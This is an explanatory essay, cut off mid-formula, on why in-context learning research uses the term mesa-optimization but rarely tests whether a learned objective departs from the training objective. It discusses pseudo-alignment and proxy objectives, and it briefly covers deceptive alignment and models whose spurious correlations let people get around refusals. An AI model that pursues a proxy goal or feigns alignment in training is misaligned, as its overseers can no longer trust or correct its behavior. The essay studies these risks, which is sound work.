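# Why in-context learning researchers rarely adopt the inner-alignment framing

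## In-context learning and inner alignment: the background

In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task by using examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Training may produce a model that runs its own optimization process, and that process may have a different objective from the training objective. Inner alignment, a problem from research on AI risk, is the problem of making the two objectives match, including on inputs unlike the training data.

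Since 2022, some papers on in-context learning have described small trained models as "mesa-optimizers", a term that five researchers coined in 2019 to discuss inner alignment. These papers mostly study how the inner process works and how well it performs, and rarely examine whether its objective could be wrong. No one seems to have published a survey asking their authors why, so an explanation has to rely on what the authors write, what their experiments show and, with more caution, inference about their motives.

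### Learning from the prompt

The usual example of in-context learning is a translation prompt. A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog". The two finished pairs are enough for the model to do this without an instruction to translate.

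Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In their few-shot setting, the prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples, and the weights stayed fixed. They described training as an outer loop, in which the model slowly builds up skills, and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop, which runs while the model processes a single input. They stayed neutral on whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognizes one from its training data. Their caution is worth keeping because a model can recognize a familiar task without anything like an optimizer.

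It is easier to measure how much a model has learned from its examples when they are numbers rather than words. *Decoding In-Context Learning* (2023) includes a prompt with points described as lying on the same line: (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), followed by only the first coordinate of a fourth point, 0.49. Between the first two points, y changes by 8.4 while x changes by 0.42, so the slope is 20. The intercept is then 5, and the missing number is 14.8. The experiment gave two language models two to eight such points at a time, and the error of both models shrank as the number of points grew.

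Stronger models do this well. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 fitted linear and non-linear rules from pairs in the prompt about as well as standard statistical methods. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) drew functions at random, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy pairs from each, and asked for the value at a new point. It compared the models with a statistical method built on the correct assumptions about how the functions were generated, and with the crude rule of copying the y of the nearest x. As the pairs accumulated, the models' error generally approached that of the statistical method and stayed well below that of the copying rule, so simple copying does not explain the result.

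The models here are transformers, and later arguments depend on a few facts about how a transformer computes. Its input is a sequence of tokens: words or pieces of words in a language model, lists of numbers in the small models below. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. In an attention layer, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains for students, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The output at position t is a weighted sum of the values,

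oₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ,

where the weight αₜₛ is large when the query at position t has a large inner product with the key at position s. Attention is thus the step that moves information between positions, for instance from a finished example to the unfinished one at the end. A small feed-forward network processes each position separately between attention layers. One run of the input through the whole stack is a forward pass, and the model's prediction comes from the vector at its end.

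Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in many small steps that each move them in the direction that reduces prediction error. After training, the weights of a deployed language model stay fixed, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls them "frozen". Whatever the model picks up from a prompt must therefore be held in the vectors that pass through its layers. If a learning algorithm runs during the forward pass, the weights encode the algorithm and the vectors hold what it has learned so far.

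### The argument of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, begin with the difference between what someone optimized a system to do and what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so. No search goes on inside the cap. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function, and they require that the system represent this function explicitly. The definition concerns internal structure, so good behavior alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. (Whether in-context learners meet it is in dispute.)

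Gradient descent is an optimizer in the sense that it searches through settings of the weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer, and calls the loss it minimizes the base objective. The search may arrive at a model that itself runs an optimization process that nobody wrote into it. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that the paper offers as the opposite of "meta", and the objective of its internal process is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, described by the algorithm it runs, and not to a small agent hidden inside it.

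Why would training produce such a thing? Part of their answer is a toy model of a diverse environment. Suppose that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and that the base optimizer has a total of P units of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that performs x units of optimization by itself, on the spot, and spread the remainder over the N situations. The optimization that reaches each situation is then

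(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not, so a sufficiently varied task favors models that do their own optimizing. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls its model's simplifications questionable, but the model fits in-context learning rather well because N is enormous when every prompt contains a new rule.

Programmers choose the base objective. They do not choose the mesa-objective, and this leaves two gaps through which things can go wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between what the programmers want and the base objective they wrote down. Inner alignment concerns the gap between that base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues express the second gap in two lines:

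θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for a policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. In the second, the model picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line. Training evaluates what the model does, so any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training data will pass. Hanada writes that the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data".

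In their maze example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things take the same routes and collect the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent goes to a door, while the second navigates just as skillfully to a red object.

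Seeking red things is a proxy objective, meaning it agrees with the intended one on the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if it has such an objective, and robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across different kinds of data. They worry that a pseudo-aligned agent's skill may carry over to new situations when the goal does not. An agent that competently pursues the wrong thing could be dangerous if it were powerful enough, whereas one that merely got lost in the new maze would be a disappointment.

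Examining the training data more carefully would not always reveal the problem. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The data show which event is rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. But a mesa-optimizer that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so selection by output cannot separate them. Proxies may also have advantages. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans care directly about food and pain, which are easy to detect, and that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would need a long chain of inference to see why it should not stub its toe. A model with a convenient proxy can use that computation for better plans instead.

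Deceptive alignment is an extreme case of pseudo-alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and satisfies it during training only to serve its own objective. This requires a model that can reason about its training, which is far beyond the ability of a model that fits a line through points. Pseudo-alignment in general does not require such reasoning, so the question about mismatched objectives makes sense even for very simple systems.

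In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They thought that inducing mesa-optimization in those systems would probably require an artificial setup built for the purpose. Meta-learning, which aims to train models that can themselves learn, seemed to them the existing research closest to producing it. Within three years, researchers on in-context learning had a setup that was both artificial and a case of meta-learning.

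### The regression task and its two objectives

Garg and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer can learn new tasks from examples or only retrieve tasks seen in training. This is hard to determine for models trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly what their training data contain. So they trained a small transformer from scratch only on regression problems, including linear regression.

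1. Draw a hidden weight vector w at random from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. They used d = 20.
2. Draw inputs x₁, …, xₖ and a query input x_query from a Gaussian distribution as well, and compute yᵢ = w·xᵢ for each example.
3. Give the model the prompt P = (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query) and ask for w·x_query.
4. Adjust the model's weights θ to reduce the squared error, then start again with a new w.

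Over many draws, training minimizes

L(θ) = E[(M_θ(P) − w·x_query)²],

where M_θ(P) is the model's answer and the expectation E averages over w, the examples and the query. (In their actual training, Garg and colleagues scored a prediction after every example and averaged the errors; others score only the last.) The prompt about points on a line is a small instance of the same problem. Write each input as the pair (x, 1), and the hidden vector is w = (20, 5).

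"Weights" can refer to two different things here. The hidden vector w defines one regression problem and changes with every prompt. The model's 9.5 million weights θ stay the same for every prompt once training is over.

The trained model came close to the best possible method, least squares (the textbook formula for fitting a line or plane). With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares recovers w exactly, and the transformer's normalized error was 0.02. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. Garg and colleagues calculated that the model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and that even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. Memory therefore cannot explain the result, and the model must be computing something from the examples in its prompt.

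One candidate is an optimization process. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write the squared error on the examples of a single prompt as

L(W) = (1/2k) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

where W is a temporary linear model, a guess at the hidden w. They proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on this quantity, and they described trained transformers that work this way as mesa-optimizers, with a citation of the 2019 paper.

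This gives each of the two objectives a place in the setup.

| | Base objective, L(θ) | Candidate mesa-objective, L(W) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Error on the query, averaged over many draws of w | Error on the examples in one prompt |
| What changes to reduce it | The transformer's weights θ | The temporary model W, carried in the vectors |
| When the optimization runs | During training | During each forward pass, with θ fixed |
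| Where it comes from | The researchers write it down | Training produces it, if it exists at all |

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, make the same division explicit for models that predict the next element of a sequence. They distinguish the "base-optimization" of the training loss, which they control, from an optimization process in the forward pass, and they call the function that this process minimizes the mesa-objective.

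The two objectives are different functions even when everything works. One scores the model's answer to the query, whose correct answer is not in the prompt, and the other scores the fit to the examples in the prompt. Alignment between them therefore has to mean that reducing the error on the examples also yields good answers to queries. This could fail if we changed the setup slightly so that the last coordinate of every training input were zero, which would play the same role as the red paint on the doors. An inner process that fitted all the coordinates and one that ignored the last would give identical answers on every training prompt, and so have the same training loss, but their answers would differ on prompts with other values in that coordinate.

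### What would count as adopting the framing

"Adopting the inner-alignment framing" could mean very little or quite a lot, so it helps to separate three degrees.

At the lowest level of adoption, a paper only uses the term, describing its models as mesa-optimizers, or their behavior as mesa-optimization, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. This requires one citation and no particular experiment.

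A paper goes further when it identifies the learned objective by stating what function the inner process minimizes and giving evidence for this from the trained model's internals or predictions. An equation for a possible objective is not enough without evidence that training produces it, and a good score on the task is not enough because many algorithms can achieve one.

Fully adopting the framing means testing whether the learned objective departs from the base objective. Researchers would have to find or create conditions where the two objectives lead to different outputs, then see which one the model follows. A test under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the test data, does not automatically qualify. Garg and colleagues added noise to the example outputs and placed the query in a different region from the examples, and found that accuracy held up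 fairly well. That measures the model's robustness. Even if accuracy had collapsed, that alone would not have shown that the model was pursuing another objective, because it could equally have been failing at the original one. The maze example adds a rival objective, specified in advance, that predicts where the agent will go.

The degrees correspond roughly to two questions that Hubinger and colleagues asked. The first is when learned algorithms will be optimizers, and the second is what objectives those optimizers will have and how to align them. A good deal of research on in-context learning addresses the first question. The puzzle is why so little of it goes on to address how to align the optimizers.

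There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. In-context learning researchers may have other aims. They want to know which algorithms a transformer can represent and how quickly its error falls with more examples, and they can answer both questions without asking whether the model's objective matches the training objective. The regression task may also leave little room for a proxy objective, because fitting the examples and answering the query are so nearly the same there. Researchers may think that a model that fits a line has no goals in any sense that matters for safety, and so nothing to misalign. Finally, the cause may be social, if machine-learning conferences and the AI safety community reward different kinds of work and researchers in the two fields read too little of each other's.

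## What in-context learning papers mean by mesa-optimization

All four explanations assume that researchers on in-context learning adopted the word "mesa-optimization" but not the question of whether the learned objective is the right one. Their papers largely confirm this. But other researchers on in-context learning study failures much like that of the maze agent that heads for red things, and describe them in other terms. The gap is therefore smaller than a search for "mesa-optimization" would suggest.

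### How the word entered the literature

In the abstract of an early preprint of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass", and they discussed the result as a case of meta-learning. In the abstract of the 2023 version, published at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, they called the trained transformers "mesa-optimizers" and explained in the same sentence that these transformers "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". Both abstracts describe the same construction and experiments, so the new term gave a name to a result they already had.

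That explanation works as a definition, but it is narrower than the 2019 definition, which covered any kind of internal search and required an explicit objective. The new definition mentions only gradient descent and leaves the objective implied. Gradient descent has to minimize something, here the squared error on the examples in the prompt, but the definition gives readers no reason to ask whether that is the right objective.

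The paper also uses the word "alignment" in a sense unrelated to goals. von Oswald and colleagues report "almost perfect alignment" between a trained attention layer and one step of gradient descent. They measured the angle and distance between the linear models that the two methods produced from the same prompt. When they rescaled the inputs beyond the training range, both methods got worse in the same way. They were asking whether the layer runs gradient descent, and these results are good evidence that it runs something very close to it.

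### One passage in two versions

Their next paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, has two rather different versions. In version 1, from September 2023, von Oswald and colleagues wrote "we do not wish to comment here on the possible risks", and they offered their system to the AI safety community as a toy model of mesa-optimization. They clearly knew why the term existed, so unfamiliarity with the safety literature cannot explain why they left out the risks in this case. They thought the risks were a question for someone else, or at least for another paper. They also called mesa-optimization "a desirable feature" in version 1.

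Version 2, from October 2024, drops that passage, including its mention of the risks and the safety community. Von Oswald and colleagues still say that their experiments add "a concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization to the theory of Hubinger and colleagues, but otherwise say only that more work is needed to characterize the phenomenon outside controlled experiments.

They do not explain the change. They may have needed the space, since version 2 is laid out like a journal article, with the methods after the discussion and further material in an appendix. But the discussion still covers the debate over whether language models only memorize correlations, older work on networks with fast-changing weights, and, in two paragraphs, theories of learning and prediction in the brain. I suspect they were writing for readers in machine learning and neuroscience, though I can't confirm this from the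 text.

Version 1 contains another remark that bears on the question. von Oswald and colleagues say there that the mesa-objective "coincides with the base-objective". The formulas in version 2 make it easy to see what they could mean. Their transformers predict the next element of a sequence, and training minimizes

L(θ) = E[½ Σₜ ‖eₜ₊₁ − fₜ(e₁:ₜ, θ)‖²],

where fₜ is the transformer's prediction from the first t elements. According to their hypothesis, the forward pass minimizes

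Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ′₊₁ − Φ sₜ′‖², summed over t′ from 1 to t − 1,

where s is the observed sequence and Φ is a temporary linear model that predicts each observation from the one before. Both formulas add up squared errors in predicting the next element. They are still two different functions, like the pair in the regression task, but they measure the same kind of error, and someone who looks at the two formulas side by side will not be much inclined to worry about a mismatch.

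Besides analyzing trained models, von Oswald and colleagues designed a new component, the mesa-layer. An ordinary attention layer of the simplified kind they study can take one step of gradient descent, and a stack of them gets gradually closer to the least-squares solution. The mesa-layer computes that solution in a single step because its designers built the optimization problem into it. The mechanism is therefore inherent to the model, even though they explain in the same paper that they use "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that training produces the mechanism. *MesaNet* (2025) uses "Mesa" as the name of an architecture and compares it with others on benchmarks such as recalling facts from a long input. Readers can understand those comparisons without knowing that the word once referred to an optimizer that nobody intended.

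### A hypothesis about how in-context learning works

By 2024 the term could stand for a whole theory of in-context learning. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (NeurIPS 2024), Zheng, Huang and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as "a popular hypothesis" that a trained transformer's forward pass is equivalent to optimizing some inner objective function on the data in its input. They list it alongside other explanations of in-context learning, including that the model infers which hidden topic its input comes from, or that it performs kernel regression, which predicts by averaging over similar examples. Mesa-optimization here is an explanation that could be false, while Hubinger and colleagues used the term for something that could turn out to be dangerous.

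Zheng and colleagues ask when mesa-optimization algorithms emerge and what limits the capability of the resulting mesa-optimizer. The first question is nearly identical to the first question in the 2019 paper. The second replaces the question of what objectives learned optimizers have and how to align them. They have a reason to omit that question, because least squares on the past elements is the best available method for the sequences in their setup. Their conference slides say that the transformer takes one step of gradient descent "to optimize the optimal objective". The objective is therefore right by construction, but the optimizer may be too weak, and they prove that one step is not enough for some data.

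Zheng and colleagues also apply the label to earlier work, counting many regression studies as evidence for the mesa-optimization hypothesis. These include experiments whose main finding, as they describe it, is that a transformer's accuracy comes close to that of least squares. That reading is generous, since many different algorithms could come close to least squares in accuracy, and it shows how little a study has to demonstrate by this point for the label to be applied.

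Safety papers moved the other way. *AI Deception* (2025) defines mesa-optimization as training that produces a learned optimizer "with its own objective", then turns directly to whether this objective matches the intended one. *Institutional AI* (2026) includes the mismatch in the definition, describing learned models that become internal optimizers and pursue objectives "that diverge from specified training goals". By that standard, the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues are not mesa-optimizers, because they pursue the right objective. For Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer could be robustly aligned, and finding out whether it was aligned was supposed to be the next step. That step has little left to investigate if the definition already includes a mismatch or the examples make a match look obvious.

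### A small tally

Nine papers can be placed on the scale from the previous section, which runs from using the term, through identifying the learned objective, to testing whether that objective departs from the base objective. Two are the studies by Brown and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues, which shaped much later work. Four use the term in an abstract, a title or the name of a model. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) and *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) report experiments on language models, described below. The most recent paper, *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026), studies in-context linear regression with correlated examples in the prompt.

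| Paper | What it does | Degree reached |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Describes an "inner loop" of learning within one input | None |
| Garg and colleagues | Measures accuracy on new functions and shifted inputs | None |
| von Oswald and colleagues, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* | Matches trained weights and predictions to gradient descent on squared error | Identifies the objective |
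| von Oswald and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* | Does the same for sequence prediction, and probes the inner layers | Identifies the objective |
| Zheng and colleagues | Proves that training leads to gradient descent on least squares, under conditions on the data | Identifies the objective |
| *MesaNet* | Uses "Mesa" as the name of an architecture | The word only |
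| Si and colleagues | Tests which of two rules a language model follows | None, but tests rival rules |
| Tang and colleagues | Tests whether a language model follows a planted cue | None, but tests rival rules |
| Letey and colleagues | Calculates how correlated examples change the error | None |

These nine papers are an illustration, not an estimate. The selection favors papers that use the word "mesa-optimization", which should make adoption of the framing look more common than it is across the field, yet none of the nine reaches the third degree of adoption.

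*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) and *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* (2026) all cite *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, and the last also cites the paper by Zheng and colleagues. The table doesn't include these three on the basis of citations alone, because a paper can cite such work for a theorem, an architecture or a general claim about in-context learning without taking any view about objectives.

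Three papers in the table identify an objective in small models, but none sets out to test it against a rival. Two others set up rival rules and observe which one a language model follows, but they don't try to identify an inner objective. The experiment that Hubinger and colleagues would have wanted combines both steps, which so far appear only in separate papers.

### A wrong objective, described as poor performance

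Version 2 of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* comes close to joining the two halves. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences in which each element depends on the one before, then, without any further training, prompted them with regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The models improved as examples accumulated, but they did worse than they should have, and early in the prompt their error rose before it fell.

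The cause is that the inner process learns from every pair of neighbors, which was correct for the training sequences. In a regression prompt, x₁ and y₁ belong together but y₁ and x₂ are unrelated, and the model learns from both pairs. A prompt with n examples therefore contains n genuine pairs and n − 1 spurious ones. Ordinary least squares, run through the prompt in the same way, produced a similar error curve, including the early rise, which supports this explanation.

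One could describe this as a mesa-objective that suited the training data and is wrong for the new prompts. The optimizer still works, but it reduces an error that doesn't matter for those prompts. von Oswald and colleagues call the result "sub-optimal" and present it as a possible explanation of the early rise in error that other researchers had observed in large language models. They reduce the problem by training a separator token to place between the examples. This result is about as close as the papers in the table come to identifying a wrong learned objective, and they describe it in terms of performance.

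### Ambiguous examples

Si and colleagues began by observing that a handful of examples usually fits more than one task. For example, a prompt might contain positive movie reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The labels could stand for sentiment or subject matter. The model's label for a positive restaurant review would show which one it has picked up.

They formalized this with two features, h₁ and h₂, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to a text. In the prompt, the label y satisfies

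y = h₁(x) = h₂(x)

for every example. In the test set h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for every example, so each answer agrees with exactly one of the two. The share of answers that agree with h₁ and the share that agree with h₂ add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the model has no preference. The features that Si and colleagues took as h₁ were the original labels of standard datasets, such as sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. The rivals included length, punctuation, subject matter and the presence of particular words. Each prompt had 16 examples, and each result is an average over three sets of prompts, with 1,200 test cases.

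They tested two versions of GPT-3: the original, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had been further trained to follow instructions. Both strongly favored sentiment over rival features. But they tended to resolve the same ambiguous prompts in opposite ways when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another and the rival feature was whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The original model classified by source in 87.9 percent of cases, and the instruction-tuned model in only 28.7 percent.

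In the second part of the study, Si and colleagues tried to push the models toward the rival feature. One method was to replace half of the examples with ones in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the rival. In one case, the rival feature was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". After the change, negation predicted all 16 labels correctly, while the original task predicted only half of them. Yet the instruction-tuned model followed negation in 35.4 percent of test cases, up from 34.7 percent before the change. A plain written instruction to use negation raised the figure by 28.7 points.

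A process that simply minimized error on the examples would have switched to negation. Whatever the model was doing here, it does not look like the regression transformers, whose inner process fits the examples and little else. Si and colleagues mention the possibility that in-context learning works partly by recognizing tasks from training, in which case the model recognized the usual task for such sentence pairs and stuck to it. (The examples did have a large effect for other features. When the labels should follow the source of the text, the same kind of change raised the score from 28.7 to 66 percent, so the negation result is an extreme case.)

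### Planted shortcuts

Tang and colleagues built prompts from ordinary classification examples, such as movie reviews labeled by sentiment, and added a misleading trigger to every example with one particular label. The trigger was a common word, "movie", or a neutral sentence, "This is a shortcut." A model can learn to predict the label from the meaning of the reviews or from the trigger. In the test, they added the trigger to texts with a different label, so that a model that relied on it would answer wrongly.

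With four examples in the prompt, Tang and colleagues found that triggers greatly reduced accuracy. OPT-13B, an open language model with 13 billion weights, classified 96 percent of the texts in one sentiment dataset correctly under normal conditions. The word trigger lowered its accuracy by about 21 points and the sentence trigger by about 34. On another dataset, the trigger word "movie" lowered the accuracy of GPT2-large, an older and smaller model, from 63 to 22 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a model that was only confused by the extra word should score close to that. A score as low as 22 percent means the model is following the trigger.

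They also checked whether the triggers damaged the texts. Prompts with triggers changed accuracy on ordinary test texts by less than 5 points, except for a 6.4-point rise with GPT2-large. Adding triggers only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The drop appears when the prompt pairs a trigger with a label and the test reverses that pairing.

Their claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts is weaker. For the four OPT models, in order of size from 1.3 to 13 billion weights, the average drops over the three sentiment datasets are about 10, 6, 9 and 20 points with the word trigger and about 30, 34, 31 and 33 points with the sentence trigger. The largest model stands out with the word trigger, but there is no real trend with the sentence trigger.

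These models are several generations old, so the numbers are not a guide to current ones, but the general problem has persisted. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that more recent language models rely on spurious links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. Those links come from the training data, not from the prompt, which makes them closer to the red doors. Getting around refusals is plainly a safety problem, yet the paper discusses the reliance as a spurious correlation and a vulnerability, not as a wrong objective.

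### What the other words cover

"Shortcut" is the closest term to "proxy objective" in this literature. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey by Song, Li and colleagues, describes shortcut learning as the use of "simple, non-robust decision rules" that hinder generalization. Like a proxy objective, a shortcut gives right answers on some data and wrong ones elsewhere, and you find both by separating two things that had always occurred together. Hanada's textbook explains a mesa-optimizer's objective by comparing it with a shortcut. In his example, a classifier of cats and dogs has learned that white animals are dogs, a rule that worked on its training data.

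The comparison helps students, but it overlooks the difference between a rule and an objective. "White means dog" is a rule that maps an input directly to an output. A search process uses an objective to compare options, which can produce behavior that no fixed rule would have listed in advance. The red-seeking agent can plan a route through a maze it has never seen, whereas a classifier can follow a shortcut to the wrong label without planning anything. Si et al. and Tang et al. show that models follow unintended rules, but they do not claim that anything inside the models searches for ways to satisfy those rules. Describing their results as evidence of mesa-objectives would add a claim about internal structure that behavior alone cannot support.

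The ambiguity also arises at a different stage. In the maze, two goals coincide throughout training. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two features coincide in a single prompt after training has ended, and only the user's intention makes one of them correct. The language model's training loss does not determine whether 0 and 1 in an invented prompt stand for sentiment or subject matter. The prompt corresponds to the training data in the maze, and the language model corresponds to the base optimizer, which has to select among rules that fit equally well. Si and colleagues call the resulting preference a "feature bias" and say they have no conclusion yet about how such biases arise in training. The 2019 question would apply to what the model learned in training that gave it this preference.

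"Distribution shift" covers more than either term, and it does not separate a loss of skill from the pursuit of a wrong objective. Not every safety paper separates them either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "inner misalignment" for the difference between the best solution to a perfectly specified training problem and the solution that training finds. That difference includes errors from limited data and from stopping the optimization early, so a model that misclassifies a few images would count as misaligned. Every transformer in the regression experiments is also misaligned in this sense, because its error is not zero.

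Some safety researchers do treat shortcuts as part of their subject. In one task from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model trains on 4,038 restaurant reviews, chosen so that the positive ones mention the ambiance and the negative ones do not, and is then tested on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern. The design closely resembles that of Tang and colleagues, except that the cue is in the training data. In the same study, the models also answer questions about what they would do as ruler of the world.

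The word "alignment" is the least reliable guide. When Si and colleagues write about "misalignment", they mean that a model's preferred feature is not the one the user had in mind, which is the ordinary English sense and close to the safety sense. In the ICLR 2026 paper *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, "alignment" is between the tasks seen in training and the tasks in the test. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat alignment as one of six stages in a model's life, after training and before use. This makes it easy to overlook an alignment problem that arises during training, inside a model that is only learning to predict the next number.

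## A field that measures what models can learn and how fast

In-context learning researchers may leave out the question of whether a model has learned the wrong objective because they set out to answer other questions. Brown and colleagues had shown that a language model can pick up a task from its prompt, and nobody could explain how. The papers that followed mostly try to explain it. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask, "What convergence rate does the algorithm Transformers learn for linear regression achieve?" In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ask whether transformers can learn algorithms like gradient descent "by training over random problem instances". In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen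 and colleagues (2023) ask how transformers learn in context "beyond implementing simple algorithms".

These questions concern expressivity (which algorithms an architecture can represent with some setting of its weights), whether training finds those weights, and sample efficiency (how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows). Showing that a model's mesa-objective differs from the base objective on prompts that never appear in training would answer none of them. The architecture could still represent the same algorithms, training would still end at the same weights, and the average error on ordinary prompts would be unchanged.

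### One attention layer, one gradient step

Much of this research builds on a short algebraic result from von Oswald and colleagues, that a layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn the inner products between the query and the keys into positive weights that add up to 1, while linear attention uses the inner products themselves as the weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives a particularly clean version of the result.

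Let each example be one token, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let the final token be (x, 0), because the model does not know the answer yet. Choose the key and query matrices so that they copy the x part of a token and drop the rest. The inner product between example i and the final token is then xᵢ·x. Choose the value matrix so that it keeps only the y part, multiplied by a constant η. The attention layer then outputs

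ŷ = Σᵢ (η yᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

Now forget about attention and fit a linear model w to the same examples by gradient descent. The squared error and its gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

At w = 0 the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so a step of size η leads to w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction of this model for x is w₁·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the attention sum with the brackets in different places. (The loss here adds up the errors, whereas the formula in the background section averaged them over the k examples. With the averaged loss, the step size has to be k times as large to produce the same step.)

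For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a starting weight of w = 0, the gradient is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, one step moves w to 2, so the prediction for a query of 3 is 2·3 = 6. The attention layer reaches the same number without computing w. Its inner products are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, its values are 0.2·2 = 0.4 and 0.2·4 = 0.8, and the sum is 3·0.4 + 6·0.8 = 6.

The hidden rule is y = 2x, so 6 is exactly right, but only because 0.2 happens to be the ideal step size for these two inputs. If the second pair were (3, 6), which follows the same rule, the gradient would be −20, the step would move w to 4, and the prediction would be 12 instead of 6. The step size is stored in the layer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Several of the results below are due to this limitation.

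The softmax would break the construction because it would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would return a weighted average of the labels, about 3.9. No positive weights that add up to 1 could bring that average above 4. Theorists therefore usually study linear attention. Besides being convenient, these simplified models share some of the training behavior of full transformers, as *Context Collapse* (2026) points out. For instance, the optimizer Adam beats plain stochastic gradient descent on both.

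This shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. They also built the layer by hand as above and tuned its step size on 10,000 tasks. After correcting for a difference in scale, they averaged the trained and hand-built weights, and the resulting model had the same loss as either. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that performs badly, so this is strong evidence that the trained layer uses the same method as the hand-built one. Stacks of several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and were described well by a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to even out the curvature of the problem.

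### What transformers can represent

Bai and colleagues show how far expressivity results can go. One of their theorems concerns ridge regression, which minimizes

(1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where N is the number of examples. The second term penalizes large weights, which helps when the data are noisy. The theorem says that for any tolerance ε, some transformer predicts to within ε of ridge regression with

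L = ⌈2κ log(BₓB_w / 2ε)⌉ + 1

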